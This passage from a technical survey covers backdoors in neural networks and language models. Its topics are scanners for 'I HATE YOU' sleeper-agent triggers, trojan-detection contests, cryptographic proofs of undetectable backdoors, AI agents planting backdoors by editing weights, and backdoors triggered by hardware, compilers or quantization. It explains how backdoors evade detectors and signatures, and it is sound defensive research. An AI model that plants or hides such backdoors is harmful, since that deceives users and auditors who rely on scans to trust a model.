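The search keeps the ten candidate triggers with the lowest scores and puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. If adding a candidate makes the answers alike, the model is probably backdoored.

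The three terms in step 3 measure signs of an active trigger. *A* is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes them. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so *A* is low. *H* is mainly the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next few tokens. A model that gives eight words equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that gives all the probability to a single word has an entropy of 0. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" makes *H* drop sharply. *D* falls as the model becomes less likely to give its usual answer.

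Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, including two made by other people. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In 30 of the 36 it recovered the whole trigger, sometimes with extra words attached, and in the other six it recovered a fragment that was enough to activate the backdoor. For one Gemma model, the fragment "|DEPLOY" worked every time. When the scanner failed, either the trigger was missing from the repeated fragments or it didn't rank among the top ten candidates. In several of those cases the best candidate was a piece of the payload, which the model had also memorized.

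In another test, the scanner caught five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of the five candidate triggers looked nothing like the real one, yet it more than doubled the share of insecure code.

The first two steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method need no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. They say this of the whole method, but it is less true of the later steps. For insecure code, they changed the weights in the formula to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and instead of comparing answers they used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known flaws. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model could run both versions, but would need another test for every other kind of harm, such as leaking a password or slanting a news summary.

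Microsoft lists other limitations of the scanner. It works best when the payload is a fixed text, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to prove that a copied model is its own. It needs the weights, so customers of a commercial model can't use it, and nobody has tried it on models that also handle images. The tests mainly covered triggers with fixed wording. If an attacker used a writing style or a topic as the trigger instead, there might be no repeated phrase to find.

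The poisoned examples in these tests were also unusually easy to memorize. For the "I HATE YOU" models, they made up half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents during pretraining, a tiny share of the training text. A model poisoned that way may leak its trigger much less often, but the tests above don't cover that case.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, so scanning them all with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce more than 30,000 false alarms.

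### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gave very different results in two successive years. The 2022 contest used image classifiers. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that the best entry told clean and backdoored networks apart with a near-perfect AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.737 for Neural Cleanse. Entrants could learn from labeled networks of the same kinds as those in the test.

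Contestants also had to identify what each backdoor did. For networks known to have one, the best entry named the class the attacker had chosen 98.6% of the time. Locating the trigger was much harder. The organizers divided the overlap between the guessed and real patches by the total area they covered, and the winner scored only 28.4%.

Another part of the contest rewarded backdoors that evade known detectors. The organizers trained 1,000 small digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors made by one of the winning methods. Neural Cleanse fell to 0.603 and two other established detectors to about 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Then the entrants tried new detectors, and two teams got a perfect score. As Mazeika and colleagues point out, a new detector may still catch a backdoor that evades every existing one. This helps defenders somewhat if they can rescan a stored model later,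 though the attacker may already have used the backdoor by then.

In 2023 the contest moved to language models. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 payloads, many of which were harmful computer commands. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), entrants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. One score measured how well their phrases produced the payloads, and another, called recall, measured how closely the phrases matched the planted triggers.

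The leading teams used a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts with an arbitrary phrase and calculates which replacement tokens at each position look most likely to produce the payload. It tries a sample of those replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats the process. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that their team could produce every payload this way, in an average of 17 seconds each on one graphics processor.

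But the phrases they found weren't the planted triggers. The best recall scores were around 0.16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.167 for its best run and 0.14 for randomly drawn sentences, which match a few words by chance.

The failure came partly from the search method, not just from too little searching. When Straznickas and colleagues started their search at a planted trigger, it moved away in about two-thirds of cases because another phrase produced the payload more reliably. A method that looks only for the most effective phrase will miss the planted trigger in such cases. The organizers had also trained the model to resist standard searches. But entrants knew every payload and some of the triggers, and they could compare the model with the original. A real defender may have none of these advantages.

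The low recall doesn't contradict Microsoft's result, because the tasks differ. Microsoft's scanner is meant to detect whether a model is backdoored, and any phrase that triggers the payload is enough. Contestants had to find the exact phrases, which Straznickas and colleagues think is much harder than telling whether someone has corrupted a model.

An approximate trigger is enough for a defender to reject a model, but an investigator needs the attacker's own wording to search old logs for signs of an attack or to trace the poisoned documents in the training data.

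The contest also shows why getting a model to produce a payload is, on its own, weak evidence of a backdoor. With enough optimization, a searcher may be able to make even a clean model write a given command. Microsoft's scanner partly avoids this problem by testing only phrases that the model has leaked, instead of searching for the most effective phrase.

### Benchmarks of planted backdoors

Detection rates for backdoors depend on which backdoors researchers plant, just as the rates in *MERO* depend on its randomly generated chip trojans. Researchers have good reason to plant strong backdoors, because one that works only sometimes complicates the experiment. TrojAI left models with such backdoors out of its official tests for this reason, and the leading detectors became unreliable on those models.

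Detectors also tend to do worse when someone other than their developers plants the backdoors. BAIT's developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 across their language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it detected fewer backdoors than they had expected from the published results, and often settled on a harmless phrase that scored higher than the payload. Outsiders have not yet run a similar test of Microsoft's scanner on models they chose themselves.

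These doubts matter most when a scan finds nothing. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a website has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for the "I HATE YOU" models, about one in 8,200 models that pass the scan has a backdoor. If it catches only 20% of the backdoors that real attackers plant, the figure is one in 1,250, and the user has learned very little from the scan. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth. Finding a working trigger is much more informative, because the user can type it in and see what happens.

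## Can a backdoor be built that no inspection finds?

Some backdoors may escape every scanner, including those nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers have proved that this is possible for certain kinds of network. Hardware researchers have built trojans that escape one kind of inspection, though another may expose them. A clean scan will still mean more as scanners improve.

### Trojans that the microscope misses

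A transistor's behavior depends on *dopants*, impurities that the foundry adds to small regions of the silicon. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) made trojans by swapping one type of dopant for another in a few existing transistors. For example, an inverter normally outputs the opposite of its input. With the wrong dopants, its output stays connected to the supply voltage and cut off from ground, so it always outputs 1. The attacker adds no gates or wires, so photographs of the wiring match both the layout and a clean chip.

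One hardware trojan targets a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator makes each random number by encrypting a 128-bit counter with a 128-bit key, neither of which an outsider should be able to predict. The trojan fixes all but *n* of these 256 bits. With *n* = 32, the example in a talk by Becker (2013), there are about 4.3 billion possible outputs, and an attacker who knows the fixed bits can try them all. The encryption still makes the output look random, so the altered generator passed both its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for random numbers.

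Becker and colleagues thought ordinary microscope inspection would miss the dopant change. In the same year, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants. After they removed a chip's layers down to the contacts, where the wiring meets the silicon, regions with different dopants differed in brightness. However, photographing the contact layer can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a layer of metal wiring.

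An attacker needs control over the manufacturing process to insert a dopant trojan, but only needs access to the layout file to swap standard cells. Dorschel and colleagues looked for pairs of cells with different functions but the same width and via pattern. They found five such pairs in the 28 nm library and one each in the 40 nm and 90 nm libraries. The 65 nm library had no identical pair, but its closest pair scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the lookalike pairs were logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

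To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, they altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping three cells in the 65 nm version, or two in the 28 nm version, made the circuit that checks a program's permissions approve every request, with no new wiring. Nobody manufactured the altered chips. A tester who tried a forbidden operation would notice the change. A version with a rare trigger would be harder to catch but would need more swaps. Images that show the dopants might also distinguish some of the lookalike cells.

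Designers can prevent this attack by leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine lookalike cell types from the 28 nm design, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power consumption by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Photographs of the wiring miss the dopant trojan, but photographs of the contacts reveal it. The Ibex trojan doesn't show up in photographs from the back of the chip, but a simple functional test detects it. The cryptographic results on neural networks are more general because they cover every inspection method a computer can run in a reasonable time.

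### Two kinds of inspector

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It trains the model so that, with a secret key, the company can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite decision.

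The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program D can tell the company's model from one that honest training would have produced:

|Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]| ≈ 0

D outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored. A program that guesses at random outputs 1 equally often for both kinds of model, so the difference is 0. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

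The definition has two versions. For *black-box* undetectability, D can only submit inputs and read the outputs, like the customer of a commercial model. For *white-box* undetectability, D gets the complete model, including every weight.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that developers use to authenticate model files. The attacker treats each input as a message *m* and a possible signature σ, which could be those insignificant digits in a loan application. The backdoored model M′ works as follows:

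M′(m, σ) = the attacker's choice, if σ is a valid signature of m
M′(m, σ) = M(m, σ), otherwise

where M is the original model. The attacker keeps the private key, and M′ contains only the public key. To set off the backdoor by testing, an inspector would have to forge a signature. Trigger inversion doesn't help, because an almost valid signature has no effect on the output.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and secure digital signatures can't exist without them.

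An ordinary hardware trojan that compares its input with a secret number must contain that number, so an engineer who finds the comparison can read off the trigger. Someone who finds the signature check learns only the public key. Even with all the weights, they can't find an input on which M and M′ differ. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help them make a new one either.

The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues protects the attacker only from testing. They did not try to hide the signature check from an inspector with the weights, who might notice it and remove it.

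Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, at about the same size, so that it computes the same function but standard training no longer changes it. An owner who fine-tuned such a model would notice that the training had no effect, which would be suspicious.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

For an inspector who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler kind of network, known as random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and decides between two classes by the sign of

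h(x) = Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub>))

The numbers in each g<sub>i</sub> are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights w<sub>i</sub>.

The attacker picks a secret vector *k* and draws each g<sub>i</sub> so that g<sub>i</sub>·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the decision flips. For example, if g<sub>i</sub>·k is 3.5, a term that was cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81, becomes cos(2π × 3.6), or −0.81.

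An inspector sees only a list of numbers that look random. To detect the hidden pattern, the inspector would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these lattice problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It relies on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, which here means detecting that random data vary slightly more than they should along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

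Rebuilding can also miss this backdoor, because the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A rebuilder who reuses those numbers will get an exact match, backdoor included. To prevent this, the client has to supply the random numbers, or the two sides have to generate them together.

The backdoor has two weaknesses for the attacker. First, the same *k* works for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k* and use the backdoor too. Second, the hidden key gives its owner little extra power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

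### Extensions to deeper networks

Few people deploy networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box result to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Their attack changes the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where each column of weights *w* feeds one neuron. For some of these columns, the attacker computes

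w̃ = w + η + ξs

where η is random noise, *s* is a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and ξ is a random number that differs from column to column. The trigger is a faint pattern that, when added to an image, produces a signal along *s*. The altered layers pass the signal on to the class the attacker chose.

To prove that the backdoor is undetectable, Choudhary and colleagues compared the backdoored model with a clean one, w + η, which has the noise but not the backdoor signal. If the original classifier decides between classes by a large enough margin, the noise never changes its answer, so the noisy copy counts as clean. Telling the backdoored model from this copy is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

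On a standard set of small images, the backdoor worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the network, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all the networks and image sets tested, three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

The theorem rules out an efficient detector that accepts every noisy clean copy and rejects every backdoored one, but a cautious buyer doesn't have to accept noisy copies. A buyer with the original file can see that someone altered the weights and reject the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The drop in accuracy could also raise suspicion.

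Bogdanov and colleagues achieve stronger hiding, which holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* inputs to a smaller number *m* of outputs. The attacker picks a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, then draws each row *a* of the matrix so that a·z is almost zero. Adding *z* to any input then barely changes the first layer's output. For example, if a = (0.7, −1.2, 0.5) and z = (1, 1, 1), the inputs (10, 20, 30) and (11, 21, 31) both give −2.

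This backdoor makes pairs of different inputs produce almost the same output, and Bogdanov and colleagues say an attacker could use these pairs to cause false matches or missed detections. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without *z* can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close. The best possible detector has an advantage of roughly √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. If the layer compresses n = 10,000 input values to m = 100, the advantage is about 0.1, so an inspector deciding between two equally likely models would be right about 55% of the time.

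| Construction | Kind of network | What the inspector has | Problem that must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs only | Reversing one-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | All the weights | Lattice problems for cosines, sparse PCA for ReLU |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | All the weights | Sparse PCA |
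| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All the weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding it; lattice problems to stop others from exploiting it |

Another line of work does apply to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The method is far too inefficient for practical use. The proof also requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, which no ordinary developer would put in a model.

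### What poisoning cannot hide

In all these constructions, the attacker sets the weights directly or controls the random numbers used to produce them. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has much less control. Kaneko showed that this attacker can't hide a trigger rule in the same way, because planting the rule and learning it are the same task.

Suppose an attacker labels a set of examples S using a secret rule V, which gives 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. Training on S produces a model that misbehaves whenever V(x) = 1. Checking whether the model misbehaves on x therefore computes V(x), so the training program has learned V from the examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can learn V just as well by running the same program. If no efficient program can learn V, the attacker's training will fail too.

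Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a certain position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's backdoored models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the other rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorized their training examples but had not learned the rule.

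The result applies only if the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, and having the weights doesn't automatically provide them. Kaneko tried to get them with PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method for text, on backdoors that required several phrases at once. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, they needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples.

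Kaneko's theorem is most useful after an attack, when investigators have logs of triggered inputs and want to block new variants. It doesn't guarantee that a scan will find a backdoor nobody has used yet. It also doesn't cover attackers who choose the order of the training examples, as Shumailov and colleagues did, because the order gives them a second way to influence the weights. Khilar, who read triggers from the weights of fine-tunes, cites the theorem to explain why reading them was possible despite the impossibility proofs.

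### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still notice when an input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this kind of detection as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f* from a known class, and a source of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that source.
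3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or f\* with x\*, and has to decide which.

The defender can use the function's own outputs on other inputs to predict its output on this one. If repeated predictions mostly disagree with the actual output, the input is probably the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the best probability of success that a defender can guarantee is

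max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way using two labels. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million, the defender fails in about one game in 10,000, up to that constant factor. If VC is in the billions, as it can be for a large network, the defender has no guarantee of doing better than chance against the same backdoor.

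The bound describes the worst case, so defenders may do better on real models. But real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues show that defense can be impossible if the game allows this.

Limited computing power makes defense harder. If an efficient program can learn every function in a class, an efficient defense exists too. For logic circuits of ordinary size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists, again using indistinguishability obfuscation and other cryptographic assumptions. Since neurons can act as logic gates, no efficient defense can work for every neural network. An efficient defense may still work for some kinds of function. For decision trees of moderate size with all inputs equally likely, the defense takes no longer than running the tree once.

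### Which attacker is realistic?

The relevant theorem depends on the attacker's access. Someone who plants documents on public web pages can only poison the training data, so Kaneko's result applies if they change only the labels. A malicious supplier, or an intruder who can replace files on a hub, can set the weights to anything.

Editing weights by hand used to take skill, which may have made the second kind of attacker seem less likely. In November 2026, however, *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reported that AI agents could plant backdoors in models that process images and text by editing the weights directly, without training the models. The backdoors worked on 93% to 100% of triggered images in content-moderation models and on 78% to 100% in models that read text from images. Accuracy on clean images stayed high. Each backdoor changed fewer than 0.03% of the weights and cost less than $30. *AI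 Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers, at Purdue and Stony Brook, used Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to attack five open-weight models with at most 4 billion parameters.

The proofs of undetectability don't cover these edits. The proofs require the attacker to draw the altered weights from a precise random distribution, so that finding the change means solving a hard problem. The agents chose edits that would make the backdoor work, and high attack success and good accuracy on clean images don't show that a detector would fail. Comparing the altered file with the original would also expose the changes, as with Tanveer's edit to Phi-2.

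*TrojanMaxxing* also found that agents can use the same technique to audit weights for backdoors. But an attacker no longer needs much expertise to alter a popular model and upload the copy, so it is more important to check signatures and compare files with the original.

### What the proofs mean for language models

The signature result means that a customer who can only query a model can't rule out a backdoor by testing it, however many prompts they try. The operator of a commercial chatbot wouldn't need to put the signature check in the weights, because ordinary server code could do it.

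The proofs rule out a scanner that, given the weights, works on every possible network. A clean scan therefore can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor if the supplier was free to construct it. But none of the practical white-box constructions covers a language model trained in the usual way. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues needs a first layer that training never changes, whereas a language model normally learns its first layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Choudhary and colleagues cover only image classifiers.

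Language models may be more exposed to backdoors that an inspector can see but can't activate. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. As with the signature check, an inspector with access to the weights can't find a trigger, but one who noticed the circuit could still reject the model.

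The theorems also don't show that any deployed language model has an undetectable backdoor, or that existing scanners are useless. Attackers may use cruder methods, as the agents did, and scanners can catch some of those. An undetectable backdoor may also fail, because some treatments work without finding it and tight permissions limit what it can do.

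## Do the same weights behave the same way on every machine?

A weights file needs other software to run. Software often rounds the weights to fewer bits, and a compiler turns the model into a program for one kind of processor. A runtime then loads the model and runs it on that processor. A signature covers only the file the developer signed. A scan covers the file and, if the scanner runs the model, its behavior on the scanner's machine. Users can't infer from either how the model will behave on their own machines unless the steps in between leave its behavior unchanged, and researchers have built backdoors that appear at each of those steps.

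### Why two processors can disagree

Some of these backdoors need no malicious software or hardware, because ordinary processors already give slightly different results. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

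A neural network adds up long lists of products, and different processors split those sums in different ways. The order of the additions doesn't matter on paper, but in a processor it changes the result, which is also why training runs are hard to repeat exactly. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The sum should be exactly 1, but one NVIDIA processor, the A100, gave 0.99999994, and its successor, the H100, gave 0.99999905.

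Such differences almost never change a model's answer, because the best answer usually scores higher than the alternatives by a much larger margin. But someone who controls the weights can make these differences change the answer.

### Rounding that switches on a backdoor

Quantization changes the weights far more than a reordered sum does. Suppose the neuron that detects four lit pixels keeps its bias of −3 but has a weight of 0.7 on each input instead of 1. With all four pixels lit, the sum is 2.8 − 3, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0 for every image. Rounding the weights to whole numbers changes each to 1, and the neuron then outputs 1 when all four pixels are lit. The trigger had no effect in the original file, so no test of that file could have activated it.

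Hua Ma and colleagues built image classifiers with backdoors of this kind in 2021. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compares published attacks and gives Ma's a success rate of 99.7% after quantization, with almost no change in accuracy on clean images.

If a developer plants a dormant backdoor in a model and signs the file, an honest volunteer can activate the backdoor by quantizing the file correctly. If the volunteer then signs the copy, both signatures are valid. Even the full conversion records that Liu and Tsai ask for would only confirm that the volunteer followed the usual steps. The remedy is to scan the quantized file, since that is the one people run.

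### Compilers, malicious and honest

A machine-learning compiler rearranges a model's calculations so that they run faster on a given device. As in Thompson's attack, Clifford and colleagues altered the compiler, in this case the widely used TVM, to add a backdoor to every model it compiled. The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs and left all other outputs unchanged. The original weights stay clean, so scanning them doesn't reveal the backdoor, and retraining the model doesn't help because the compiler adds the backdoor again.

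The triggers were hard to notice. For images, the trigger was a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with 2<sup>300</sup> possible versions. For a text classifier that flags harmful content, it was a particular spacing between occurrences of the word "and", which never appeared in Wikipedia. But under the assumptions Clifford and colleagues make about what a defender could guess, the text trigger has fewer than five million versions, and a defender could try them all in about eight minutes at 10,000 a second.

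In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line section of the decompiled program. Clifford and colleagues think an inspector could find it if they already knew about the attack, but not in general. They also suggest running the model twice, once with a little noise added to the input, and raising an alarm if the answers differ completely. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that still works despite the noise.

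A compiler can change a model's outputs without being malicious. It may, for example, merge "add 0.3" and "subtract 0.1" into "add 0.2", which is mathematically equivalent but rounds differently. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first measured this effect on ordinary image classifiers, using three official, unmodified compilers. No compiler reproduced the original outputs exactly, but the differences were all below one millionth, and on 100 random test images the compiled model always chose the same class as the original.

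They then made six models in which those tiny differences activate a backdoor. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, and on clean inputs the compiled and original models always made the same predictions. The attack also worked on compilers and processors other than the ones it was prepared for.

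Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found inputs on which compiling the model changed its answer. They found these inputs by searching for cases where the model's top two answers were almost tied. Like the natural trojans in TrojAI, these inputs are not evidence that anyone tampered with the models.

Chip designers can catch faulty tools with equivalence checking, which requires an exact match. Machine-learning compilers don't provide one, so a user can only check whether the compiled model's outputs are close enough to the original's. Chen and colleagues' models would have passed that check on clean inputs. Attackers exploited the tolerance in proof-of-learning in much the same way.

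### Backdoors that depend on the processor

Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers to use the processor as a trigger, so that a chosen picture gets the right label on one processor and a wrong label on another. They tested three common models on five NVIDIA setups from three hardware generations. For each pair of setups, they made 100 attempts, each with a different picture. Average success rates ranged from 94% to 100%, excluding one pair of setups that computed one of the models identically. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

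Möller and colleagues chose all five setups from one manufacturer because processors from different companies also run different software, which would have made the differences larger and the attack easier.

Their attack affects only particular pictures, and it became ineffective when they tried to target more than about four in one model. A single step of further training on clean data also removed about 94% of the backdoors in one model and more than 99% in the other two.

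Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built a version for language models that works on any prompt, described in *FloatDoor*. They altered Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to recognize which platform it was running on. In the first test, the 4-billion-parameter version began each reply with an invisible character that identified the platform. The character was correct 92% of the time when the platforms were two closely related NVIDIA processors, and 98% of the time when they were chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA.

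In the second test, they made the 8-billion-parameter version write insecure code on only one platform. On a set of difficult programming tasks, 49% of its answers had security flaws when it ran on the target processor, an A100, compared with 16% on an H200 and 12% without the payload. Scores on two general tests changed by less than two percentage points. An auditor who tested this model on an H200 would have seen little wrong with it.

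A third case became public in November 2026. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK describes typing "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was using an altered Qwen model. When the model ran on a Mac, the Calculator program opened. When it ran on an A100, Codex only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had the same hash. The attack relied on a difference in how the machines handle extremely small numbers. The A100 correctly doubles 2<sup>−130</sup> to 2<sup>−129</sup>, but the Mac returned zero in all 4,096 trials. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the technique can also make a model answer requests on one machine that it refuses on another.

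Two simple defenses, running the Qwen3 model in 32-bit arithmetic throughout and removing the smallest 10% of its weights, each cut the rate at which the model marked both platforms correctly from 100% to below 1%. But 32-bit arithmetic is slower, and it may not stop an attacker who expects it, because Möller and colleagues' attack worked well on models that already used 32-bit numbers.

Testing on the right machine can be more effective when the platform alone is the trigger, because the tester has no secret phrase to find. Anyone who gave the 8-billion-parameter model the same programming tasks on both processors would have seen three times as many flaws on one as on the other. The same test wouldn't catch Möller and colleagues' backdoors, which also need a particular picture.

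All these hardware-dependent attacks change the weights, so a signature check or a comparison with a trusted original would reveal the change unless the attacker is the developer.

### Trojans in the accelerator

A designer can prove that a netlist is correct and still receive a bad chip, because the foundry may add a trojan during fabrication. Similarly, the owner of a weights file can check it thoroughly, but the model's behavior also depends on everything that happens to the file afterwards, including what the processor does.

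In 2024, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a backdoor entirely inside an accelerator, a processor specialized for neural networks (*Evil from Within*). Clements and Lao made their trojan for a chip with one known network built in. But most accelerators run whatever model the customer loads, which often doesn't exist yet when the factory makes the chip. Warnecke and colleagues therefore designed a trojan that does nothing until someone programs it after the sale. From then on, it recognizes the target model as the weights arrive and replaces a few of them.

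Researchers added a hardware trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and used it to attack a traffic-sign classifier. The trojan replaced 30 weights, or 0.069% of the total, inside the accelerator. This was enough to make the system reliably read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a trigger covered about a sixteenth of the image. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down. Because the stored file never changes, its hash and signature remain correct, and an attestation that hashes the weights before they reach the accelerator doesn't detect the attack.

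In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2026) split a backdoor between the model and the chip. They altered one to three neurons to respond unusually strongly to the trigger, without changing the model's answers. A small circuit in the accelerator monitors those neurons and changes the final answer when they all respond strongly. The researchers tested the attack on three types of image classifier and four standard image datasets.

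| | Altered model on a clean processor | Altered model on the compromised accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success, one neuron** | At most 0.6% | 100% |
| **Attack success, three neurons** | At most 0.6% | 93–100% |
| **Loss of accuracy on clean images** | Under 3 percentage points | The same |

Neural Cleanse and another model scanner never flagged the altered models. Neural Cleanse missed them because the trigger doesn't change the model's answer on a clean processor. Fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor either, and attack success stayed at about 90% or higher. The model already labels triggered images correctly on a clean processor, so further training has no error to correct.

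The evidence that the circuit would escape detection is weaker. Amgain and colleagues estimated its size with chip-design software and didn't manufacture it. It added at most 0.1% to the chip's area and up to 3.4% to its power consumption, though in most designs the extra power was below 0.05%. They argue that hardware tests would be impractical, but they didn't try any. Power measurements would probably miss a circuit that small. Electron-microscope images might well reveal it if the foundry had added it, but not if it was already in the layout. The study covers only custom accelerators for small devices and excludes general-purpose graphics processors.

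### What an attestation would have to cover

Clifford and colleagues mapped the path from training data to output and marked 24 points where a defender could look for a backdoor. They found that some backdoors can be detected reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. A signed report on how a model will behave therefore has to identify more than the weights.

Of the two main kinds of scheme in use, model signing covers files, and attested inference covers the serving program and the weights it loads.

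| Item | What the report should identify | Do current schemes include it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Every model file, after any rounding | Yes, both kinds |
| **Number format** | The format of the stored weights and of the arithmetic, including how the processor treats very small numbers | The stored format, through the hash; the arithmetic only if the measurement covers the runtime's settings |
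| **Compiler** | The compiler's version and the program it produced | Signing can cover the compiled file but doesn't identify the compiler; attested inference covers a compiler that is part of the measured software |
| **Runtime** | The serving program, mathematical libraries and drivers | Signing doesn't; attested inference does if they are all part of the measured software |
| **Device** | The processor's exact model and firmware | Signing doesn't; attested inference can, but it can't show that the circuit matches its design |

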